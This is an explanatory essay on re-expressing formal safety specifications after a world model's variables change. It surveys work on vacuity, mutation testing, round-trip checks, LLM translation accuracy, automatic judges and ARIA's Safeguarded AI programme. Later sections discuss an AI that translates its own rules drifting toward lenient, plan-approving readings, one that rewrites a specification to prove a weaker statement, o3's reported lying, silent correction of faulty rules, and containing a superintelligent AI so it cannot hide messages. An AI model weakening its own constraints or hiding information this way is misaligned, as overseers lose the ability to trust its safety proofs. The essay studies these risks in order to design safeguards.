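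There is less evidence about how well people answer questions about single cases. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents a tool that asks users such questions. In one example, two formulas about adding an item to a list differ only when the item is "null", meaning no value. But in the paper's experiments, a program that already had the correct formula answered the questions in place of a person.

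### Comparing two separate translations

To find a disagreement, the engineers need at least two candidates. They can get them by having two people translate the rule without consulting each other, or by running a program several times.

In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, Hall and Eiers (2026) had a language model formalize each of 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine five times. A solver found that the five versions differed in meaning for 12 of the requirements. One difference that a careful reader could easily miss came from requirements that set one threshold for flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and another for "200 to 400 mL/min". The versions treated a flow of exactly 200 mL/min differently.

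The model then rewrote the 12 requirements until all five versions agreed. Their agreement shows that the new wording is clearer to the model, but not that the threshold is the one the machine's designers wanted. The tool therefore passes the rewritten text to a person for review.

Agreement is also weak evidence when the translators share assumptions. Five runs of one model share the same training. Two engineers who have only seen the robot drive with its arm folded might both translate "speed" as base speed. It would be better to ask one engineer who works on the wheels and another who works on the arm.

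Translators also can't disagree about something the new vocabulary can't express. Once "access" replaces the gate and door variables, no two translations can differ on whether only the gate is open. *NeuroSTAR* (2026), which compares formulas from several generators, found that its main limitation in formalizing laws was missing atomic propositions, the basic true-or-false statements in its formulas.

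### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

A system satisfies a rule *vacuously* when the rule holds only because its condition never arises. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) gives the example of a rule that every request must eventually receive an acknowledgement. A model with no requests satisfies this rule vacuously. Beer and colleagues developed an early method for detecting vacuous satisfaction in hardware verification, and Kupferman and Vardi extended it to a wider range of formulas.

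For a simple "if–then" rule, a solver can check whether the condition is possible and whether any state would break the rule. The first check catches the piecemeal translation of Rule B, whose condition could never be true. The second catches the translation of speed as "always stopped", under which no state breaks Rule A. Both miss "base only", because a person can be near while the base is moving fast.

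The result can depend on which other statements the solver assumes. In the dialysis study, one requirement calls for an alarm if the pressure in a vein line falls below a limit. Hall and Eiers found that the pressure could fall that low under the basic facts about the machine. But another requirement states that the pressure always stays at least 22.5 mmHg above the limit, so with both in the model, the alarm never has to sound. A person has to find out whether the machine can actually guarantee that margin.

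Goldweber and colleagues report that in January 2022 the company Notional Finance found that a flaw in a verified program could have let someone spend the same money twice. The proof had passed despite the flaw because part of the specification was vacuous.

A rule can hold vacuously without anything being wrong, though. If the gate stays locked during the night shift, for example, Rule B holds vacuously in a model of that shift. In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues note studies in which users didn't consider every vacuous pass a problem, although Beer and colleagues claimed that such passes always pointed to a real fault.

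### Damaging the rule or the controller on purpose

*A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* describes vacuity in terms of *mutation*, which means making small, deliberate changes to a specification. If a system still satisfies the specification after part of it is changed, that part wasn't contributing to the result.

Goldweber and colleagues' tool mutates a specification and reruns the proof. It discards mutants that are equivalent to or weaker than the original. If the proof passes with a remaining mutant, the tool reports that mutant, and the engineer examines what the original allows but the mutant forbids.

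Suppose the translated Rule A limits only the base's speed, but the controller happens to keep the arm slow near people as well. One mutation replaces "base speed" with "arm speed", and the proof still passes. The translated rule permits states in which a person is near, the arm is fast and the base is slow, but the mutated rule forbids them. This difference shows the engineer that the translated rule doesn't limit arm speed.

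However, if the controller does swing the arm fast beside people, the proof fails for the mutant and the tool discards it, so the test gives no warning in the more dangerous case. Goldweber and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may find nothing when both the specification and the program are faulty, though they consider this rare.

*MutDafny* (2025) mutates the program instead. The engineers could alter the controller so that the arm swings fast near people. If the verifier still accepts it, Rule A is too weak. This would expose "base only" regardless of what the original controller did, as long as a person or tool produces that alteration.

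*Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues, 2023) reports that the specifications from two case studies detected only 40% and 60% of randomly generated faults. Some of the missed faults may be harmless, so a person has to review them before tightening the specification.

Mutation can also test the checks. Hall and Eiers wrote a faulty version of each dialysis requirement, including one that reversed what the machine should do when the fluid was too cold. None of the 64 faults made the requirements contradict each other, so a consistency check would have missed them all. Comparing each faulty formula with the original exposed 63 of them. The remaining formula was identical to the original when expressed in the model's 85 variables.

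### Round trips

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) uses a round trip that starts from an English rule. A language model turns the rule into a formula, describes the formula in English, and turns that description into a second formula. A solver then compares the two formulas. Across 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law, a separate model estimated 1.4 to 2.5 times more drift in meaning for rules that failed this test than for rules that passed.

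A test should compare the formulas as well as the wording. Vatsa and colleagues had several reasoning models explain access policies and rebuild them from the explanations. Depending on the model, the explanations of the original and rebuilt policies were 91% to 96% similar, but 36% to 94% of the rebuilt policies were equivalent to the originals.

Round trips are good at revealing lost information but often miss a mistake that carries through every step. Amrollahi and colleagues call agreement between the two formulas "necessary but not sufficient" because both may have the same wrong meaning. For example, if the first formula wrongly limits only the base's speed, an accurate description will say that the base must not move fast near people, and the second formula will also limit only the base.

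In the tool from Amster and colleagues, one model describes the formula in English without access to the requirement, and a second model compares the description with the requirement. On the set of verified programs, this method caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the correct pairs. Giving the first model the requirement lowered the average score by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points across the four formal languages they tested.

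This comparison could catch "base only" if the original requirement prohibits any part of the robot from moving fast near a person. If it limits only the robot's "speed", the second model's interpretation of that word would be a guess, just as the engineers' was.

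## How accurately AI systems translate specifications

Engineers with hundreds of rules to re-express will probably want a language model to do much of the work. How well it does depends on what counts as a correct translation. After speed splits into base speed and arm speed, a new version of Rule A could meet any of three standards:

- It parses. The old wording, "when near is yes, speed is not fast", still does, because the grammar hasn't changed.
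- It fits the new model, which means that it uses only variables and values the model contains. The old wording fails this, but "when near is yes, base speed is not fast" passes.
- It means what the old rule meant. "Base speed" passes only if the author of Rule A didn't care about the arm.

A program can quickly check whether a rule parses and fits the world model. To check the rule's meaning, engineers need a person's judgement, a proof that the rule is equivalent to a trusted translation, or an assessment by another AI model. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) reports that researchers who translate mathematics into formal languages typically use easier tests, such as whether the result type-checks or whether a program can prove it. Neither test can show that a true statement is the one somebody intended.

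### Carrying a change through a model

None of the studies discussed below tests whether a language model can re-express a safety specification for a revised world model. The closest is *Change-Aware Round-Trip Benchmarking of LLMs for Reliable and Efficient Artifact Co-Evolution*, by Dao, Bucaioni and Cicchetti. They took ten UML class diagrams, each paired with a database schema that describes the same data, and applied ten kinds of edit to each pair, including splitting a class and merging two classes. They made every edit by hand in both the diagram and the schema, so they knew the right answers. They then asked a language model to convert the edited schema into a diagram, and that diagram back into a schema.

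With four models, this produced 800 diagrams and schemas. The researchers tested whether each one loaded in a standard tool, compared it line by line with the right answer, and checked whether it preserved the edit. The models handled small edits reliably but struggled when an edit reorganised the structure. GPT-5 often recognised the change but didn't carry it through coherently. DeepSeek V3 often kept the intended meaning but occasionally produced a file that wouldn't load, so an output can fail the loading test and still come close to preserving the edit.

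Re-expressing Rule A is harder in one respect, because it requires deciding what an old term should now mean. The researchers had already made each split before the model saw the schema, so the model never had to make that decision. The equivalent task for Rule A would be to write "the faster of base speed and arm speed" in another notation after somebody had already chosen that meaning.

AI systems also translate less accurately when there is more to change. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLMs to support co-evolution between definitions and instances of textual DSLs*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 update files after a change to the grammar of the language they were written in. They tested ten small languages, with ten runs for each, and measured *precision*, the share of a system's answers that are right, and *recall*, the share of the right answers that it gives.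 Both were at least 94% when fewer than 20 lines needed changing. At 40 lines, Claude's recall was 85%, and GPT-5.2 failed entirely on the two largest files. Engineers could give the model a long specification in short pieces, but a strict translation done in pieces can come out lenient, as happened with Rule B.

Older language models needed a lot of supervision. In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4 to split and merge database tables. About 30% of the results were low quality, and people needed about 175 hours to check 2,600 examples. In *Software Model Evolution with Large Language Models*, Tinnes, Welter and Apel (2024) had a language model suggest the next edit to an industrial software model, and 62.30% of its suggestions made sense.

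### Writing constraints for a given model

Attarwala, Chouchen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Fail at OCL Generation?*, tested how well six language models wrote OCL constraints from 115 English requirements, each with a UML class diagram. Because the models started from English and not from an old constraint, their scores aren't comparable with those of the rule-based tools.

For each requirement, the researchers took a model's most common valid answer out of ten. They ran it on two hand-made test cases, one that satisfied the requirement and one that violated it. The best result came from GPT-5, after a prompt that told it to reconstruct the diagram as a graph first:

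| Outcome for GPT-5 | Constraints (of 115) |
|---|---|
| Right verdict on both test cases | 91 |
| Not valid OCL | 10 |
| Used an element or path that the diagram doesn't contain | 5 |
| Misused an OCL operation | 5 |
| Faulty logic | 4 |

Software would catch most of these errors, since only the four with faulty logic clearly need a check of meaning. But two test cases are a weak check of meaning, even though the researchers designed them to expose common mistakes. Suppose both test cases for Rule A put a person beside a robot, with its base and arm both stopped in one case and both moving fast in the other. All four readings of "speed" would pass, including the one that uses the slower of the base and arm speeds.

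The models did much worse on constraints that follow several links through the diagram. Across all six models, they got 76.9% right when the constraint needed no links, 46.7% when it needed two and 6.3% when it needed three, although only seven requirements were in the last group. Revising the world model can add links. For example, if "speed" becomes the speed of each joint of the robot's arm, a rule that used a single property now needs links from the robot to the arm and from the arm to the joints.

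The layout of the prompt also made a large difference to one model. For the same diagram, DeepSeek V3.1 got 30 constraints right when the prompt listed the classes first and 85 when it listed the links between them first. Many of the wrong answers left out the line that names the class the constraint applies to.

### Statements that compile but say something else

Mathematicians can write statements in Lean, a language whose software checks that every symbol is used correctly and every proof is valid. A statement *compiles* if Lean accepts its symbols and types, which roughly covers the first two standards. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often a statement compiles but has a different meaning from the English.

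One study used 227 statements from four university textbooks. Its main system was GPT-5.2 with a drafting tool, a search tool and access to Lean's error messages. Of the system's 227 translations, 198 compiled, and two graders, a separate call to GPT-5.2 and one to Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 131 of those. Three mathematically trained reviewers examined only the 67 that compiled but were rejected by the graders, and a majority of the reviewers judged 54 of these to be wrong. At least 27% of the translations that compiled therefore differed in meaning from the original statements.

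One of the translations was wrong because Lean's main library defines the inverse of a matrix differently from ordinary mathematics. Ordinarily, only some matrices have an inverse. The library gives every matrix one, using the zero matrix where no true inverse exists. The textbook says that a nonempty set of matrices that is closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Under the library's definition, a set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions but doesn't contain the identity, so the translation is false. The symbol looked right but covered different cases, as with the redrawn "near".

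In another translation, a condition about loops never used the loop, so it was always true. The seven other systems the researchers tested made many obvious errors of this kind, including statements that are true whatever their terms mean and assumptions that nothing can satisfy.

Without any tools, 54 of GPT-5.2's translations compiled and the graders accepted 45. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the graders accepted 127, so the number that compiled without being accepted rose from 9 to 76. An engineer who lets a model revise a rule until the verifier stops reporting errors should expect many more good translations, but also many more bad ones that the verifier won't flag.

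A translator can also repair a mistake in the original without reporting it, which *FaithformBench* (2026) calls "silent correction". In its example, a claim assumes that 3ˣ = 5, and changing one number in the claim from 45 to 51 made it false. The translation program Kimina correctly declared x a real number when it translated the original claim, but declared it a natural number when it translated the false one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the second translation was vacuously true. If a model did this to a faulty safety rule, the engineers would lose the evidence that the rule was faulty.

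Newer models do far better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced translations that compiled for 94.3% and 96.0% of the 227 statements. When GPT-5.2 was the only grader, it accepted each model's translations for 83.3% of the statements, compared with 20.7% for its own translations without tools. Claude Opus 5.5, with access to Lean, and then GPT-6.1 Sol reviewed the 54 rejections. They attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the grader.

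This doesn't show that the two models are nearly perfect. Nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Terms in textbook mathematics also have settled definitions, while a term like "speed" in an old rule may not.

### Matching ontologies and medical codes

Published scores for matching ontologies can make the task look easier than it is. *KROMA* (2025) tests matching systems by giving them 25 candidates for each term, always including the right one, but engineers who revise a world model don't know that a right answer exists. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Macilenti and colleagues in which a prompting method lost most of its accuracy on a larger, unpublished set of matches. The method failed where one concept was broader or narrower than the other,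 which is common after variables are split or merged.

Many revisions also require matching one term to an expression, such as "speed" to "the faster of base speed and arm speed". In one test in *Improving LLM-based Ontology Matching with fine-tuning on synthetic data* (2025), the small model Llama 3.1 8B had 10% recall and 26% precision on such matches. These scores are poor, but they are weak evidence of how a large model from 2026 would perform.

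*Managing Map Cardinality in Automatic Disease Classification Mapping* (Purja Pun, Basilakis and colleagues, 2026) used another small model, Qwen3-8B, to map medical codes from one classification to another. A separate program first selected at least five candidate codes with similar descriptions, and the model then chose all that matched. In three chapters of diseases, the model's precision was 63% to 71% and its recall 75% to 85% when mapping ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM. Its precision was lower, 47% to 58%, when mapping the Australian version of ICD-10 to ICD-11. Offering more candidates lowered precision and hardly improved recall, because the extra codes were for related conditions that didn't match.

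A frequent error was choosing a code at the wrong level of detail. When the model chose a broad parent code, it was a parent of the right code 11% to 37% of the time, depending on the chapter and the versions. A parent code might be good enough for a search, but it would make a rule apply to more cases than intended.

The researchers scored the model against official tables rather than patients' records. For ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, those tables were the GEMs. If the forward table is the answer key, a model that chooses all seven codes for ulcerative colitis gets one right and six wrong, even though a rule about everyone with the disease needs all seven.

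### How often automatic judges accept a wrong translation

Since people can't review every translation, engineers will want a program to judge some of them. The most important measure of such a program is its *false-acceptance rate*, the share of wrong translations that it accepts. This rate can be high even when nearly all the translations the program accepts are right.

*Beyond Compilation* reports an audit in which three people reviewed 59 translations by Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as judges, had accepted 46 of them, and the human majority agreed on 44 (96%). But only six of the translations that compiled were wrong, and the judges had accepted two of those six, a false-acceptance rate of one third. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. One reviewer also thought that one of the two was correct.

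The table compares this pair with LeanScorer, an earlier automatic judge, and with two methods that use a second model in other ways:

| Judge | Translations judged | Wrong ones accepted | Right ones rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together | 53 by Aristotle that compiled | 2 of 6 | 3 of 47 |
| LeanScorer | The same 53 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 47 |
| Review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol | 69 that GPT-5.2 had rejected | 10 of 57 | 4 of 12 |
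| Back-translation by Amster and colleagues' tool | Specifications of verified programs | 5.5% | about 8% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the translations differ in difficulty. The human verdicts are also imperfect. Pairs of reviewers agreed on only 70% to 75% of the 69 translations in the third row. The two models rejected four of the translations in that row that the human majority had judged right, and a check in Lean confirmed that two of the four contained errors.

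A proof of equivalence is more reliable, but it needs a translation that somebody already trusts. The researchers compared 40 translations that an expert had confirmed with 183 others that the judges had accepted. A program searched for Lean proofs that the two statements in each pair implied each other, and found them for 113 pairs (62%). The other 70 are undecided, since failing to find a proof doesn't show that two statements differ. For a small finite model like the robot's, a solver can settle every pair, so the only difficulty is finding a trusted translation.

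As translators improve, a judge's rejections become less useful. Suppose a share e of the translations is wrong, and the judge rejects a share f of the right ones and accepts a share m of the wrong ones. The share of its rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a check wrongly flags 10% of correct translations and misses 10% of wrong ones, 79% of the translations it flags are wrong when 30% of all translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are. In the second case, reviewers would see eleven false alarms for every real error, and might stop looking carefully.

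Most judges also give one verdict on a whole statement. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, object that this hides which phrase is wrong and what assumptions the verdict depends on. They propose matching the original and translated statements phrase by phrase and labelling each match under stated assumptions. For a safety rule, this would give separate verdicts on "near", "speed" and "fast", so a reviewer could go straight to the doubtful one. Definitions also need judging, but *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier work didn't measure whether they kept their meaning. It provides 200 labelled statements and definitions for testing judges.

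### Forty predicates

A translated specification is correct only if all of its predicates are translated correctly. If each of 40 predicates has a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%.

| Chance that each predicate is right | Chance that all 40 are right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 13% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 99% | 67% |
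| 99.9% | 96% |

To have a 95% chance of getting all 40 right, the engineers would need about 99.87% accuracy, or one error in 780 predicates.

The later models in the Lean study give a rough idea of how accurate the best systems are. The review found one error among the 214 translations by GPT-6 Astra that compiled, and three among Opus 5.5's 218. Even if the review caught every error, the chance of getting 40 translations all correct would be 83% at GPT-6 Astra's error rate and 57% at Opus 5.5's.

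Errors needn't be independent. If one misunderstanding of "speed" makes many predicates wrong at once, a specification with no errors becomes more likely at the same average accuracy. When each of 40 predicates has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right can be anywhere from 20% to 98%, depending on how the errors are related. But when related errors occur, they can damage many rules together.

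An automatic judge makes it more likely that every predicate is translated correctly. Suppose it accepts a third of the wrong translations and rejects 6% of the right ones, as in the Aristotle audit, and people fix any errors in the translations it rejects. They would need to review only about three of the 40 predicates, and the chance that all 40 end up right would rise from 45% to 77%. Nearly one specification in four would still contain an undetected error.

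### When the judge makes the same mistake

The 77% figure holds only if the judge is as likely to catch this translator's errors as it was to catch the errors in the audit. If the judge and the translator misinterpret "speed" in the same way, the judge will accept the mistake every time, and the chance falls back towards 45%.

Adding a second judge may not help much, because it may make the same errors as the first. If two judges each accept a third of the wrong translations, both will accept only a ninth of them when their errors are independent, but a third when their errors are identical.

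Across all the systems in the Lean study, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Two good judges should agree on correct translations, but human auditors found that three of 70 translations accepted by both were wrong. At that rate, about 56 of the 1,309 would be wrong, while Gemini removed at most 17 wrong translations. The researchers don't treat the agreement as independent confirmation, because different language models tend to make related errors.

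One possible reason is that models from different companies learn from much of the same text. If most writing about mobile robots uses "speed" for the speed of the base, models from three companies might all produce "base speed" for Rule A.

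## Approving a revised specification in guaranteed-safe AI

If an automatic judge can make the same mistake as the translator, someone still has to decide when a translated rule may replace the old one. This decision is most delicate when the rule restrains the same system that translated it. That could easily happen in guaranteed-safe AI, where several proposals have AI systems write much of the specification. For example, Dalrymple and colleagues describe one kind of specification in which AI systems write the parts and people audit them.

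### ARIA's tools for changing a model

Safeguarded AI, the programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), is building software for writing world models and specifications and for checking proofs about them. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, proposes four things that would help when a model's variables change:

- *A meta-ontology.* This is a common framework in which people can define and combine modelling languages, such as differential equations and circuit diagrams. It includes a structure for version control.
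- *Versioned artefacts.* A database stores models, specifications and proofs as structured objects instead of text, and keeps abandoned branches. When two changes conflict, it names the constraint they violate, whereas a text-based tool only shows which lines differ.
- *Conditional writes.* The database can refuse a change that arrives without a proof.
- *Run-time monitoring.* Software checks whether incoming observations fit the world model and reports anomalies.

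Suppose one engineer replaces speed with base speed and arm speed while another adds a rule about speed. A text-based tool may accept both edits because they change different lines. Ammann's database should report that the new rule uses a variable that no longer exists. If the engineers made every change conditional on proofs, the database could also require each old axiom to hold after translation. But translating "speed" as base speed can pass that check, and a proof of the resulting Rule A would be valid.

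Monitoring could help with the redrawn "near". If a swinging arm changed "near" to yes while the base and the person stood still, the monitor could flag a change that the old model doesn't allow, but only once the robot was running. An overly lenient Rule A would trigger no warning, because a fast arm beside a person is consistent with the model's dynamics.

Ammann expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, people will mainly have to trust the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme's goals therefore include tools that help people audit them by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

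### From a gatekeeper to a toolkit

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out the programme's original plan for a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another AI system act only within agreed limits.

| | 2024 thesis | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Show that the gatekeeper works in at least one real application | Build an open-source toolkit for modelling and verification |
| AI that helps write models and specifications | The programme would adapt frontier models for this | The programme no longer funds this |
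| Early applications | Physical systems such as electricity grids | Cybersecurity first |
| Hoped-for effect on the world | Agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand AI risks |
| Changes to a model's types and schemas | An open research question | Versioning and merging as design goals |

ARIA dropped the machine-learning work in November 2025 and moved £18 million from it to the programme's tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that he had come to expect many of the necessary capabilities to arrive by default. A team using the tools will therefore probably rely on a general-purpose model for translation, and may have no say in what the developer trained it to do. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser and Ammann now directs the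 programme.

Neither thesis gives a procedure for re-expressing a specification when its variables disappear or change meaning. The 2026 thesis describes how the tools should handle conflicting changes, but not how to choose a rule's new meaning. The question isn't new to the programme. ARIA's *Programme Discussion Report* (2024) lists version-controlled knowledge among the topics that participants at a March 2024 workshop raised but didn't discuss in a formal session.

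The mathematician John Baez, who follows the project from outside, doesn't describe such a procedure either. In *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), a post on his blog Azimuth, he reports that the project had narrowed to software for programming with category theory, a general theory of how to build systems from smaller ones, and example applications. He expected several of the researchers to write a 300-page account of the theory by September 2026. That account may describe a procedure. In *Category Theory* (Moby-Dick and Baez, 2026), an online discussion, he describes the aim as letting people tell an AI exactly what they want and check that it complies. After a variable is split, people first have to work out what they now want before they can tell the AI.

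### A conflict of interest without a motive

Without a procedure, a team might let the system that plans the robot's work translate the rules too. The argument against this has three steps:

1. After a split, a merge or a redrawing, several translations are admissible.
2. A lenient translation makes the system's plans easier to approve.
3. A process that keeps whatever gets approved will therefore collect lenient translations, even if nothing in it prefers them.

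Renaming a variable gives the translator no choice, so the argument doesn't apply there. For other changes, the engineers might try to remove the choice. Dalrymple suggests a general way to do this in a July 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. He would keep a superintelligent AI in a secure container and give it only problems with a single right answer. For a protective mask, the engineers would specify the cost, weight and efficiency, and then perhaps 50 ranked tiebreakers, such as the smoothest shape. The AI would have to prove that only one design was best, which would leave it no room to hide a message in the design. Dalrymple guesses that tasks suited to this method generate 5% to 12% of GDP.

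Once somebody fixes the correspondence, there is only one strict translation, which the AI can calculate and, for a small model, a solver can confirm. But the correspondence itself is not uniquely determined. Engineers could rank candidates by de Blanc's score, for instance, but for the robot this may favour base speed. Forcing a single answer stops the system from choosing in its own favour, but the answer may still be wrong.

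The second step follows from the definition of a specification. If translation X permits every course of events that translation Y permits, any plan is at least as likely to satisfy X as Y. In the notation of Dalrymple and colleagues, ψ(π, m) can't be lower under X than under Y. A mistake in translating an assumption about the surroundings is convenient when it assumes too much, as when the strict translation implied that nobody is ever near the robot. Some translations are convenient only for particular plans. For example, using base speed favors a plan that swings the arm fast beside people, and using arm speed favors one that drives fast past them.

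Selection can then favour the convenient translation without any intent. Suppose a system drafts 100 translations of Rule A, each with a plan for the robot's work. It has no preference between two readings of "speed", but more of the plans pass under one of them:

| Reading of "speed" | Drafts | Share of plans that pass | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The faster of the two speeds | 50 | 20% | 10 |
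| Base speed | 50 | 80% | 40 |

Half the drafts limit only the speed of the base and put no limit on the arm, but these drafts make up four-fifths of those approved. If the developers then train the system to reproduce the approved mix, and the pass rates stay the same, base-speed drafts will account for 94% of the next round's approvals. These pass rates are invented, but the share of base-speed drafts would grow whenever they passed more often than the others.

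The effect occurs only if the translation can change while the plan is being tested. If someone fixes the translation first, and a failed proof can lead only to a new plan, the proof results can't influence which translation is chosen.

ARIA's early documents don't clearly rule out the effect. The 2024 thesis proposes making several copies of one frontier model and training them for different jobs, including writing specifications, finding proofs and controlling the final system, though it also requires teams of people to audit the world models. The 2024 workshop report suggests using the verifier's results as a training signal to make AI systems easier to verify, and separately mentions an AI system that refines the model and specification. Training that refining system on the same signal would reward lenient translations.

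### Evidence that the pressure matters

The best evidence discussed so far comes from the Lean study. Once GPT-5.2 could see Lean's error messages, it produced many more translations that compiled but failed the graders' check. Some of the increase may have come from harder statements that it couldn't compile before, and the study didn't test whether the wrong statements were more lenient.

Dalrymple and colleagues cite research in which AI systems met their designers' specifications without doing what the designers intended. In the interview, Dalrymple blames the frequent lying he saw in o3, an older OpenAI model, on excessive training to pass automatic checks. He offers this as his own explanation, without measurements.

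Dalrymple argued in 2025 that AI systems would find it much harder to exploit a proof checker than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. That is a good reason to prefer proofs when the specification is fixed, but a system that can also rewrite the specification can prove a weaker statement instead of exploiting the checker.

The researchers who studied hospital safety indicators warned that people face the same conflict of interest. An engineer whose robot has to be working by Monday also has a reason to read "speed" as base speed, so replacing the AI with that engineer wouldn't solve the problem.

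### The case for letting AI systems translate

There may soon be too many rules for people to translate alone. Ammann writes that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that engineering and auditing methods designed for human authors haven't kept up. AHRQ needed dozens of specialists for a single conversion of its hospital indicators. Dalrymple thinks auditing formal models of the relevant science could take many thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists working with AI assistance.

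He doesn't expect those models to need new physics soon, because physicists have tested current theories far beyond the scales that matter for infrastructure. He may be right, but that gives little reason to expect fewer revisions of a model like the robot's. Its engineers split the speed variable because an arm can move separately from its base, and they didn't need new physics to discover that.

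Slow translation can also be dangerous, because the robot may keep running on a model that its engineers know is wrong while people review the new rules. If the old model leaves out the arm and a careful review takes a month, the robot may run for that month without a rule about the arm.

Human translators also make mistakes, as UML's broken constraint and the user study of access policies show. The studies discussed earlier don't compare people with current models on the same revised safety specification, so it is unclear which would make fewer errors.

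A team can get much of the benefit of AI help without giving the AI the final decision. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could propose specifications, criticise them and find cases where two candidates differ. This saves the approver time in finding such cases, and the approver can check each one without trusting the system that found it.

### Using a separate translator

The team could assign the translation to a person or AI system that gains nothing when a plan passes. The translator should finish before seeing the plan. If the translator and the planner are copies of one model, they are poorly separated, because both may misread "speed" in the same way.

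The separation also fails if the team can keep asking for new translations. Suppose the translator is impartial but each translation independently has a 2% chance of being too lenient. If the team requests 50 translations, there is a 64% chance that at least one is too lenient, and that one may let the plan pass. Ammann's database would make this easier to spot because it keeps abandoned branches, so an approver could see the other 49 translations.

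The main drawbacks are delay and the need for a second team or system that understands the robot. A translator who doesn't know what work the robot does may also choose a rule that blocks useful work without protecting anyone.

### Approving only the correspondence

People could approve only the table that gives an old speed for each pair of new speeds. The table has nine lines, no matter how many rules mention speed. Software would then derive the translated rules from the table, so the planning system would have nothing to choose. Similarly, Dalrymple would use his container only where people can reliably audit the definition of a safety hazard.

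Tables quickly become too long to read. If the engineers replaced speed with three possible speeds for each of six joints, the table would have 729 lines, one for each combination of speeds. People would therefore have to approve a formula instead, such as "the speed of the fastest joint".

A simple correspondence can also have consequences that its reader doesn't foresee. The correspondence for the redrawn "near" looks harmless, but the strict translation it produces never lets the robot move fast. The approver should therefore see examples of states whose verdicts would change. New states such as "fault" have no old counterpart, so the approver needs to decide on them separately.

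### Applying the strict translation until somebody approves another

The engineers could apply the strict translation immediately and relax it only with approval. Dalrymple and colleagues describe similar "conservative" predicates, where satisfying the predicate is sufficient for safety but not necessary. Their definition of guaranteed-safe AI also allows a set of specifications, so the engineers could have the verifier check each plan against every candidate translation and accept only plans that satisfy them all.

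Under this default, an unresolved ambiguity makes a plan harder to approve, so a team that wants approval has a reason to ask someone who can resolve it.

After the gate and door are merged, the robot loses working time because it has to stand still whenever the door is open, and the approver may come under pressure to relax the rule quickly. For some systems, stopping is also dangerous. A controller that balances an electricity grid can't stop while people discuss its variables. The 2024 thesis includes a backup controller, which takes over when verification of the main one fails and has stronger guarantees but lower performance. But the backup also has a specification, and if that specification uses the old variables, somebody has to translate it before the variables change.

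Defaulting to the strictest translation guards only against the meanings on the list of candidates. For assumptions about the system's surroundings, the default must be reversed, because the more lenient translation is safer.

### Keeping the old variables

Finally, the engineers could leave the wheel counter connected and keep "speed" in the model beside base speed and arm speed. Rules A and B would keep their wording, and "speed" would still refer to the counter's reading, so nobody would have to approve a translation. This works only while the counter is in use. If the engineers remove it and calculate "speed" from the new variables, their formula is a correspondence and needs approval like any other.

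The engineers would still need a new rule for the hazard that led them to split the speed variable, because the old rules wouldn't limit a fast arm on a stationary base. The model would also grow with each revision. Every yes-or-no variable they keep can double the number of states, so keeping ten could multiply it by 1,024. After a merge, keeping both old variables would undo the reduction in states that the merge was meant to achieve.

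### An approval process for the robot

The four arrangements can cover some of one another's weaknesses. For the split of speed, the engineers could proceed as follows:

1. Keep the wheel counter and the old rules, and add the strict translation so that the arm is covered too.
2. Have a separate translator propose the nine-line table, along with some states on which other readings would give a different verdict.
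3. Ask the author of Rule A and the people who work in the cell to approve or correct the table.
4. Fix the resulting rules before the planning system proposes any new work, and send any later change back to step 2.
5. Remove the old variable only after checking that no remaining rule or proof depends on it.

This would be too slow for a model that changes every hour. The engineers could let software handle renamings and other exact changes, and collect the rest for review while the strict rules apply.

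Including the people who work in the cell takes time, but they are the ones the arm could hit. Ammann wants specifications to match what the people affected would endorse on reflection. The person standing 1.5 m from the robot has a better claim than an engineer to say whether the specification should account for the arm, though the engineer may know what the wheel counter measured.
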